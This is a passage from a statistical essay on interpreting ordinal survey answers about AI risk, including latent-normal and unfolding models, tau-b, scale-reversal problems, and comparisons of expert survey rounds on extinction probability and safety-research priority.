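| Skewed, long lower tail | 1.5d | 81% |

These are new calculations, and every row reproduces the three shares exactly. Heavier tails hardly change the mean, but skewness can change it by a factor of 2.6. The share leaning towards a higher priority stays within about two percentage points in every row, because it depends only on the shape between the two thresholds, which the answers constrain well. The mean also depends on how far above the upper threshold the 69% in the top category lie, which the answers don't constrain. The share is therefore the better figure to report when the shape is in doubt.

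Estimating the skewness instead of assuming it uses one more independent share. A three-way question has none to spare, but a five-category question with printed bounds has two, so fitting a skewed curve still leaves one for a test of fit.

For correlations, the analyst can replace the normal copula with another, such as a t copula, which makes joint extremes more common and adds one parameter to estimate. A 3 × 3 table has three degrees of freedom under the normal model, enough to allow the extra parameter, but data from a small panel will rarely show which copula is better. Welz and colleagues suggest that their robust estimator can also help if the true distribution differs from the normal mainly in its tails. In simulations with a Clayton copula and a true correlation of 0.9, it was accurate where maximum likelihood was not, but its estimates varied more and it failed to converge in 7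 of 1,000 surveys.

### Camps

If researchers fall into two camps, we can replace the single bell curve with a mixture of two, each with its own centre. Even if both curves have the same spread, we have to estimate four numbers: the two centres, the spread and the relative size of the camps. A question with three answer categories gives us only two independent shares, which means that many different mixtures fit the answers perfectly.

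The 2024 answers about the pace of AI progress split 34/29/34 between slower, current and faster. Two equal camps on either side of zero reproduce this (after rescaling to 100%) with any of the following values:

| Standard deviation within each camp | Distance of each centre from zero | Standard deviation of the whole field |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5d | 1.3d | 1.4d |
| 1d | 1.5d | 1.8d |
| 2d | 1.5d | 2.5d |

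The first row describes two tight groups, while in the last row the groups overlap so much that the combined curve has a single peak. We can't tell from the shares which row is closer to the truth. Printed bounds would help, but five bands have only four independent shares and fitting the mixture uses all of them, so testing it requires at least six bands.

Latent class analysis drops the opinion scale altogether. It assumes that each person belongs to one of a few classes, and that within a class, someone's answer to one question is unrelated to their answers to the others. If w_c is the share of people in class c, the probability of answers i, j and k to three questions is

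P(i, j, k) = the sum over classes of w_c × P_c(i) × P_c(j) × P_c(k)

The analyst needs the same people's answers to at least three questions. With two classes and three three-way questions, the data provide 26 independent shares and the model has 13 quantities to estimate, so its fit can be tested. Three yes-or-no questions provide only seven independent shares for seven quantities, and the model can fit the data perfectly even if the field has no camps.

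Finding two classes is weak evidence of two camps. Software set to find two classes will split even a single attitude into a "relaxed" class and a "worried" one, and a single attitude could also explain the links between Field's statements about AI risk. The analyst should therefore fit a model with one continuous attitude to the same answers and check whether the two-class model predicts the combinations of answers better. This comparison needs many respondents. For Field's nine five-point statements, a two-class model has 73 quantities to estimate from 111 people. Merging the answers into disagree, neutral and agree reduces this to 37, which is still a lot for 111 people.

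### Questions that both extremes reject

Suppose a survey asks whether governments should license the largest AI training runs. Researchers who want no rules would disagree, and those who want to ban such runs might also disagree because they think a licence is too weak. The latent normal model would place both groups at the same end of a scale of support for regulation, though they hold opposite views.

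Most models of survey answers are monotone, meaning that as an attitude gets stronger in one direction, agreement can only become more likely or only less likely. *Modeling Ordinal Survey Data with Unfolding Models* (Lei and Rodriguez, 2026) presents a model in which agreement can rise and then fall. It gives each person a position on a line and each answer one or two attraction points on the same line. A respondent chooses the answer with the nearest attraction point, with some random variation. The answer at one end of the response scale has a single point in the middle, and every other answer has two, one on each side. People at opposite ends of the line can therefore give the same answer.

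A survey asked 2,621 Americans to rate ten statements about immigration on a five-point scale. One statement supported a path to legal status for undocumented immigrants, but only if they met requirements such as learning English and paying a fine. The model, fitted to these answers, estimated that people at both political extremes tended to disagree with this statement, Republicans much more strongly than Democrats. An older unfolding model missed this difference because it forces the two sides to be symmetric.

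A monotone model did badly on these data. Its ranking of respondents seemed unrelated to the party they reported supporting, whereas both unfolding models largely separated Democrats from Republicans. On WAIC, a measure that rewards fit and penalises complexity (lower is better), the monotone model scored 77,064, the older unfolding model 69,431 and the new one 68,591. Even the new model often missed the correlations between answers. Its 95% interval contained the observed rank correlation for only 29 of the 45 pairs of statements, compared with 24 for each of the other two models.

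To gain this flexibility, the new model uses 16 parameters for each five-answer question, while the monotone model uses five. Fitting the new model also took about 300,000 simulation steps, compared with 11,000 for the monotone one.

With a short questionnaire, the model can fail to identify which extreme someone belongs to, because a statement that both extremes reject helps measure how extreme a person is but gives little information about the direction. For 8% of respondents in the immigration survey, the estimated distribution of their position had more than one peak. Lei and Rodriguez therefore advise against short questionnaires made up mostly of such statements. An AI survey could add a few questions on which the two extremes clearly differ, such as the preferred pace of progress.

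The model still assumes that opinions lie on a single line, and it starts from a normal distribution of people along it. It helps when the latent normal model gets the relationship between opinions and answers wrong. It doesn't give a mean in natural units, and it can't be fitted to the published answer shares from a single question.

### Reporting results without a shape

When no model is defensible, the shares of respondents giving each answer are still valid, and they support more conclusions than analysts tend to draw. In 2022, 69% of researchers wanted a higher priority for safety research and 11% wanted a lower one. The share leaning towards a higher priority must therefore be between 69% and 89%, whatever the distribution of opinion. This range assumes only that people who answer "more" want an increase and people who answer "less" want a cut, so respondents' thresholds can differ.

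The median category is equally safe. It was "more" for the priority of safety research in 2022 and "current speed" for the pace of progress in 2023. In the Cybernews poll on AGI, it was "three to five years", even if we count "impossible" as later than any date.

We can put limits on a mean only if the scale has a minimum and a maximum. If a question's answer categories have printed percentages, we can find the limits by putting everyone at the bottom of their band and then at the top. For ESPAI's 2016 question about the intelligence explosion argument, this gives a mean between 33% and 53%. For the 2024 extinction question, 49% of answers were below 10% and 26% were at least 25%, so the mean could be from 9% to 37%. The reported mean was 18.2%. The extinction range is wide mainly because the top band runs from 25% to 100%, so splitting that band at 50% would narrow the range considerably.

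Bounds on a latent correlation can be too wide to use. If a third of researchers are in the higher half on both of two questions, and we assume only that each opinion is normal on its own, the correlation could be anything from −0.73 to 0.97. Also assuming a normal copula narrows this range to a single value, 0.50. Having more answer categories per question would narrow the range too.

Kendall's tau-b avoids the problem by describing the category answers instead of the opinions behind them. A pair of respondents is concordant if the same person has the higher answer on both questions, and discordant if each has the higher answer on one. With C concordant pairs, D discordant pairs, Tx pairs tied only on the first question and Ty pairs tied only on the second,

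tau-b = (C − D)/√((C + D + Tx)(C + D + Ty))

For the invented panel of 300 researchers in the section on the polychoric test, C is 16,001, D is 5,041, and each bracket under the root equals 30,000, so tau-b is 0.37. Tau-b assumes nothing about latent opinions and works with small panels, though less precisely. But it depends on the answer options, so two surveys with different categories can give different values even if their respondents hold the same opinions.

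### Letting the normality test choose

Harshvardhan and Ranjan's software switches from the polychoric correlation to tau-b when the normality test rejects, but the two coefficients are on different scales. For the same 300 people in the invented panel, the polychoric correlation is 0.50 and tau-b is 0.37.

In this panel, a single changed answer could also switch which coefficient the software reports. The likelihood-ratio statistic is 7.5, just under the limit of 7.81, so the software would report 0.50. If one researcher moved from "less valuable, as hard" to "as valuable, as hard", the statistic would rise to about 8.3 and the software would report 0.37 instead. A table of many correlations would mix the two scales, and readers who compared them could mistake a change of method for a difference in opinion.

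The reported coefficient also depends on the size of the survey, because tests reject normality more often in larger samples. If the whole field had the same shares as the invented panel, the average reported coefficient would be about 0.47 in samples of 100 people, 0.42 in samples of 300 and 0.37 in samples of 3,000, even though the researchers' opinions were the same.

Using the same data to choose the method and estimate the correlation also makes the confidence interval too narrow. With 300 respondents, the polychoric correlation in this example has a standard error of about 0.06. Switching between the two coefficients from sample to sample adds variation of about the same size, but the software calculates the interval as if the analyst had picked the method before seeing any answers.

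A better rule is to choose the coefficient in advance, according to what the analyst wants to know. Measuring how closely two latent opinions are related requires the polychoric correlation or another model of those opinions, reported with the normality test. If the analyst only wants to know whether people with higher answers to one question tend to give higher answers to the other, tau-b works for every pair. Reporting both coefficients for every pair takes very little extra work. An analyst who still wants to choose based on the test result could run the test on a random half of the respondents and estimate the correlation from the other half. The interval would then be valid for the chosen coefficient, but with only 150 people in each half of the invented panel, the test would fail to detect the misfit more than half the time.

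## Comparing years and groups of experts

Analysts usually turn category answers into means to compare years or groups, for example to say that AI researchers have become more worried since last year, or that academics are less worried than people in industry. For such a comparison to hold, respondents in both samples must use the same thresholds, and the order of the two means must not depend on the scale the analyst chose for the latent opinion. A perfect fit in each sample doesn't guarantee either condition.

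ESPAI's almost unchanged wording helps to keep the thresholds the same. A 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked a similar question about the long-run effects of HLMI, but with different wording and a different definition of HLMI. Its median probability for an "extremely bad" outcome was 2%, while ESPAI's was 5% in both 2016 and 2022. The change of wording alone could have caused the apparent dip in 2019 and recovery in 2022. AI Impacts warns that much of the 2019 data isn't directly comparable.

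Thresholds can also move while the wording stays the same, as they did among American households.

### How a change of scale can reverse two means

The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang raised the problem of scale in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019), which examines surveys where people call themselves very happy, pretty happy or not too happy. Stretching the latent scale without changing the order of the respondents leaves all the answers the same, as explained in the section on the polychoric test. But it changes the means, and can change one group's mean more than another's.

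Let F_A(x) be the share of group A at or below the point x, and F_B(x) the same for group B. If g is the stretch and g′ is its slope, then

mean of g in A − mean of g in B = ∫ [F_B(x) − F_A(x)] g′(x) dx

The analyst can choose any positive slope g′. If group A has a smaller share than group B below every point, the bracket is positive everywhere, so A has the higher mean on any scale. If the two curves cross, the bracket is negative over part of the scale, and a g that is steep there and almost flat elsewhere gives B the higher mean.

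For example, suppose two groups of researchers say whether they are not worried, somewhat worried or very worried, and the thresholds are at 0 and 1. The first group splits 30/40/30 and the second 20/60/20. Both fitted normal curves have a mean of 0.5. The standard deviation is 0.5/0.524 = 0.95 in the first group and 0.5/0.842 = 0.59 in the second. The mean of eˣ for a normal variable is e^(μ + σ²/2), which gives these results:

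| Scale | Mean, 30/40/30 group | Mean, 20/60/20 group |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| eˣ | 2.60 | 1.97 |
| −e⁻ˣ | −0.96 | −0.72 |

The eˣ scale makes the first group look more worried because it enlarges the differences among very worried people, while the −e⁻ˣ scale makes that group look less worried because it enlarges the differences among people who aren't worried.

A group that starts with the higher mean can lose its lead in the same way. If the first group had split 30/35/35, its mean would be 0.58 and its standard deviation 1.10, so it would be slightly more worried on the original scale. On the scale −e^(−cx), the order reverses when c is greater than

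c = 2(μ_A − μ_B)/(σ_A² − σ_B²)

Here this is 0.18, so each unit of the scale counts 84% as much as the unit below it, which is a very mild stretch. If the group with the higher mean has the smaller spread, we use e^(cx) instead and swap the two variances. So whenever two fitted normal curves have different spreads, some stretch reverses the order of their means.

A firm ranking is even harder without the normal assumption, because we only know F_A and F_B at the thresholds. To be certain that group A is higher, we have to allow for everyone in A being at the bottom of their category and everyone in B being at the top of theirs. With three answer categories, this requires that nobody in A is in the lowest, nobody in B is in the highest, and A's share in the middle is no larger than B's share in the lowest. Real surveys rarely produce such answers. Bond and Lang looked at nine prominent areas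 of happiness research and report that the data fail this kind of condition in all of them, and that plausible stretches reverse the standard results.

### Medians and implausible stretches

One reply is to compare medians, as Chen, Oparina, Powdthavee and Srisuma (2022) suggest in *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes*. Any rescaling that preserves order leaves the same person in the middle. A normal distribution's median equals its mean, so an analyst who has already fitted the latent normal model can read its estimated means as medians. In the first example, the two groups have equal medians on every scale.

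But we can only work out from the shares which category contains the median. If both medians are in the same category, then to rank them we have to assume something about how opinions are distributed.

A median can also stay the same while other parts of the distribution change a lot. Grace and colleagues report that the median probability of an extremely bad outcome from HLMI was 5% in both 2022 and 2023. Over the same period, the share of researchers who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%. With 559 respondents in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023, the fall in the share is about four standard errors.

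Kaiser and Vendrik (2020) reply differently in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, arguing that reversals require people to use the answer scale in a strongly non-linear way, while the evidence suggests that people use it roughly linearly. In German survey data, they found that reversing the effects of standard demographic variables was impossible or implausible in almost every case.

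The break-even value of c shows when this reply works. Suppose one group splits 10/40/50 and another 20/45/35. Their means are 1.00 and 0.69, and their standard deviations are 0.78 and 0.82. A reversal requires c above 11, which makes each unit of the scale count for more than 80,000 times as much as the unit below it. Such a scale is implausible, but the stretch in the 30/35/35 example was mild enough to be reasonable.

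Evidence about happiness may not apply to AI risk, where people can have good reasons to use very uneven scales. Someone who cares about expected deaths would treat a rise in the chance of extinction from 1% to 2% as equal to a rise from 50% to 51%. On the log-odds scale, the first rise is more than 17 times as large as the second.

### Comparing the shares at every cut

A safer procedure starts with the cumulative shares, the share of respondents at or below each answer. Suppose we number the categories in any increasing way. To get the difference between two rounds' mean scores, we multiply the difference in cumulative share at each cut between categories by the step in score across that cut, then add up the results. So if one round has the smaller cumulative share at every cut, it has the higher mean score under any such numbering, and we can report a direction. This doesn't prove that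 its latent distribution is higher everywhere, because the latent cumulative curves could still cross between the cuts.

The question about the priority of AI safety research passes this check for 2016 and 2022, using the shares that AI Impacts published (rescaled to 100% for 2022):

| Share at or below | 2016 | 2022 | Difference, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much less | 5% | 2% | 1.6 |
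| Less | 13% | 11% | 0.6 |
| About the same | 51% | 31% | 4.1 |
| More | 86% | 67% | 4.9 |

The difference at every cut points to a higher priority in 2022. The differences at the two upper cuts are too large to attribute to chance, but those at the two lower cuts could be due to chance. We can therefore say that support for a higher priority grew, but we can't be sure that opposition shrank.

Bond and Lang's method would still reverse the means here. From 2016 to 2022, the mean of the fitted normal curve rose from 0.96d to 2.33d, but its standard deviation also rose, from 1.7d to 2.7d. If each step of d counts for less than about 54% as much as the step below it, 2016 has the higher mean. This reversal depends on the 2022 curve's long lower tail, which puts 6% of researchers below the point where "much less" began in 2016, although only 2% chose "much less" in 2022. Kaiser and Vendrik call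 such reversals highly speculative when no renumbering of the categories can produce them.

Two rounds of the same question also let us test the normal model together with the assumption of fixed thresholds. If both hold, plotting one round's z values against the other's gives a straight line. For the safety question, the slopes between successive cuts are 1.6, 0.6 and 0.9. The misfit gives an approximate χ² of 6 with two degrees of freedom, almost exactly at the 5% limit. This value depends heavily on the 13 or so people who chose "much less" in the two rounds. A straight line wouldn't prove that the thresholds stayed fixed, because moving all of them by the same amount looks the same as a change of opinion.

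When the cumulative shares cross, the analyst should describe the change in spread instead of ranking the means. For example, on the question about the intelligence explosion argument, the share answering "quite unlikely" fell from 25% to 20% between 2016 and 2022, and the share answering "quite likely" fell from 12% to 7%. The share of researchers on the side more favourable to the argument rose by 5, 3 and 4 points at the first three cuts and fell by 5 points at the last.

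The mean score rose slightly if all the steps between answers are equal, but fell if the step from "likely" to "quite likely" is more than 2.4 times as large as each of the others. It is better to report that fewer researchers chose either extreme, although even this is uncertain. The fall in the share choosing the top answer would be about 2.5 standard errors if everyone in both rounds had answered this question, and less if fewer people did.

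### Safety research and the pace of progress, 2022 to 2024

The later rounds can all be compared at one cut on the safety question, the share of researchers who wanted "more" or "much more" priority. This share was 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023, according to Grace and colleagues, and 72% in 2024, according to Portfolio. The rise from 2022 to 2023 is only about 0.6 standard errors. Even if all 1,580 respondents answered the question in 2024, the rise from 2022 to 2024 is only about 1.3 standard errors. We might therefore see these three shares even if opinion hadn't changed since 2022.

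For the question about the preferred pace of progress, we can compare three cuts between 2023 and 2024. The 2024 shares add up to 97%, so the last column rescales them:

| Share wanting | 2023 | 2024, as reported | 2024, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much slower progress | 4.8% | 9% | 9.3% |
| Any slower progress | 34.7% | 34% | 35.1% |
| The current speed or slower | 61.6% | 63% | 64.9% |

The shares cross as reported but not after rescaling, so whether we can report a direction depends on what happened to the missing 3%. Only the first row changed much, and that change is significant at the 5% level if at least about 300 people answered in each round. The group that wants a slowdown stayed about the same size, but the share of that group wanting "much slower" progress rose from about one in seven to about one in four.

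Grace and colleagues also asked to what extent people's concerns about future AI risks are due to misunderstandings of AI research. In 2022, 59% of respondents said "almost entirely" or "to a large extent", compared with 55% in 2023. The cumulative shares at the other category boundaries changed by no more than one percentage point. With at most 738 respondents in 2022 and 671 in 2023, the four-point fall is no more than about 1.5 standard errors, so there is no clear change.

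AI researchers' concern also moved in different directions for different risks, so a claim that they became more worried would need to name the risk. Between 2023 and 2024, the share with substantial or extreme concern fell by three percentage points for the spread of false information and from 79% to 77% for manipulation of public opinion. Over the same period, the median answer about human extinction doubled.

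### Why the median extinction answer doubled

On the general version of the extinction question, the median rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. Respondents answer this question with a number, so we don't have to guess at thresholds or a latent scale. But respondents prefer round numbers, which makes the median move in jumps.

In 2023, 47% of respondents gave at least 10%, so the median was 5%, the next popular answer down. For the median to reach 10%, the share giving at least 10% only had to rise to about 50%. The mean rose much less in relative terms, from 16.2% to 18.3%.

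Changing the wording had the same effect within a single round. When Grace and colleagues asked in 2023 about extinction caused by a human inability to control AI, 51% of respondents gave it at least a 10% chance, and the median was 10%. This outcome is a special case of the one in the general question, so it should be less likely. In 2022, the median was also 10% for the narrower question, compared with 5% for the general one. AI Impacts suggests that this could be noise, since different people answered the two versions, or that the more specific description made the outcome seem more likely.

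Combining the three versions gives a better measure of the change. In 2023, 46.5% of researchers gave at least 10%, when each version's share is weighted by its number of respondents. In 2024, 51% did. If the versions had similar weights in both years, this rise of 4.5 points is about 2.8 standard errors. So the answers probably shifted upwards, but the rise would require only about one researcher in 22 to cross the 10% line.

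### Changes in who answers

These standard errors assume that each round is a random sample of the same population. But ESPAI expanded from two venues to six in 2023, and its response rate fell from 17% in 2022 to 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024.

A low response rate distorts a comparison between years if respondents differ from non-respondents more in one year than in the other. Suppose 46.5% of invited researchers would have given extinction at least a 10% chance in both years. Suppose also that everyone was equally likely to respond in 2023, but that in 2024, 11% of these researchers responded and only 9.2% of the others did. The overall response rate in 2024 would be 10%, and 51% of respondents would give extinction at least a 10% chance, although nobody had changed their mind.

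So a 20% change in the relative response rate could explain the whole rise. It is much harder to believe that response rates explain the change in the safety question from 2016 to 2022, because supporters of a higher priority would need to have become more than twice as likely to respond, relative to everyone else.

AI Impacts has several reasons to doubt that concerned researchers dominate the survey. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of people who answered at least one question reached the end. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median extinction risk of 5%, the same as the whole sample.

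This is good evidence that the 5% median doesn't come from a few highly concerned researchers. It's weaker evidence about small changes between rounds, because the median can stay at 5% while many answers change. In 2023, for example, two versions of the extinction question both had a median of 5%, although 41% of people gave at least 10% on one version and 47% did on the other.

The mix of respondents also affects the results. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers who did their undergraduate degree in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee. They also expected HLMI earlier and gave a higher median extinction risk, so a sample that fully represented them would probably show somewhat more concern.

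Experts' answers may also depend on their employer. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that, in interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading AI companies. So a fall in those companies' share of ESPAI respondents could affect the survey's results.

If the mix of groups changes between survey rounds, the overall share can move in the opposite direction from the share in every group. In an invented example, the share of company researchers who find an intelligence explosion likely rises from 60% to 62%, and the share of academics rises from 40% to 41%. If company researchers fall from 30% of the sample to 10%, the overall share drops from 46% to 43%. To avoid this, analysts can compare each group with itself, or weight both rounds to the same mix of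 groups. Weighting doesn't help if the people who respond differ from others in their group.

Surveying the same people each time keeps the mix of respondents from changing, as long as they all keep responding. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points to the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel, whose repeated surveys can track how individuals update their beliefs. In 2022, AI Impacts contacted everyone who had completed the 2016 ESPAI or the 2019 survey, to compare the same researchers' answers over time.

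A panel can also detect smaller changes. Suppose 500 people answer twice, and 30 raise their answers from below 10% to at least 10% while 10 move the other way. The share answering at least 10% rises by 4 percentage points, which is 3.2 standard errors because only the 40 people who moved add to the uncertainty. With two separate samples of 500 and shares near 50%, the same rise would be only 1.3 standard errors.

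For comparisons between professions, every group should answer the same question in the same form. Grace and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Karger and colleagues that did this for the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 0.38% among superforecasters, 2% among experts on nuclear and biological risks, and 3% among AI experts.

The 95% interval for the AI experts' median ran from 0.49% to 10%, which contains the whole interval for the nuclear and biological experts, 1% to 4%. We therefore can't tell from this study which group was more worried. We also can't conclude from ESPAI's 5% and this study's 3% that conference authors are more worried than the study's AI experts, because ESPAI's general question also includes permanent disempowerment and has no end date.
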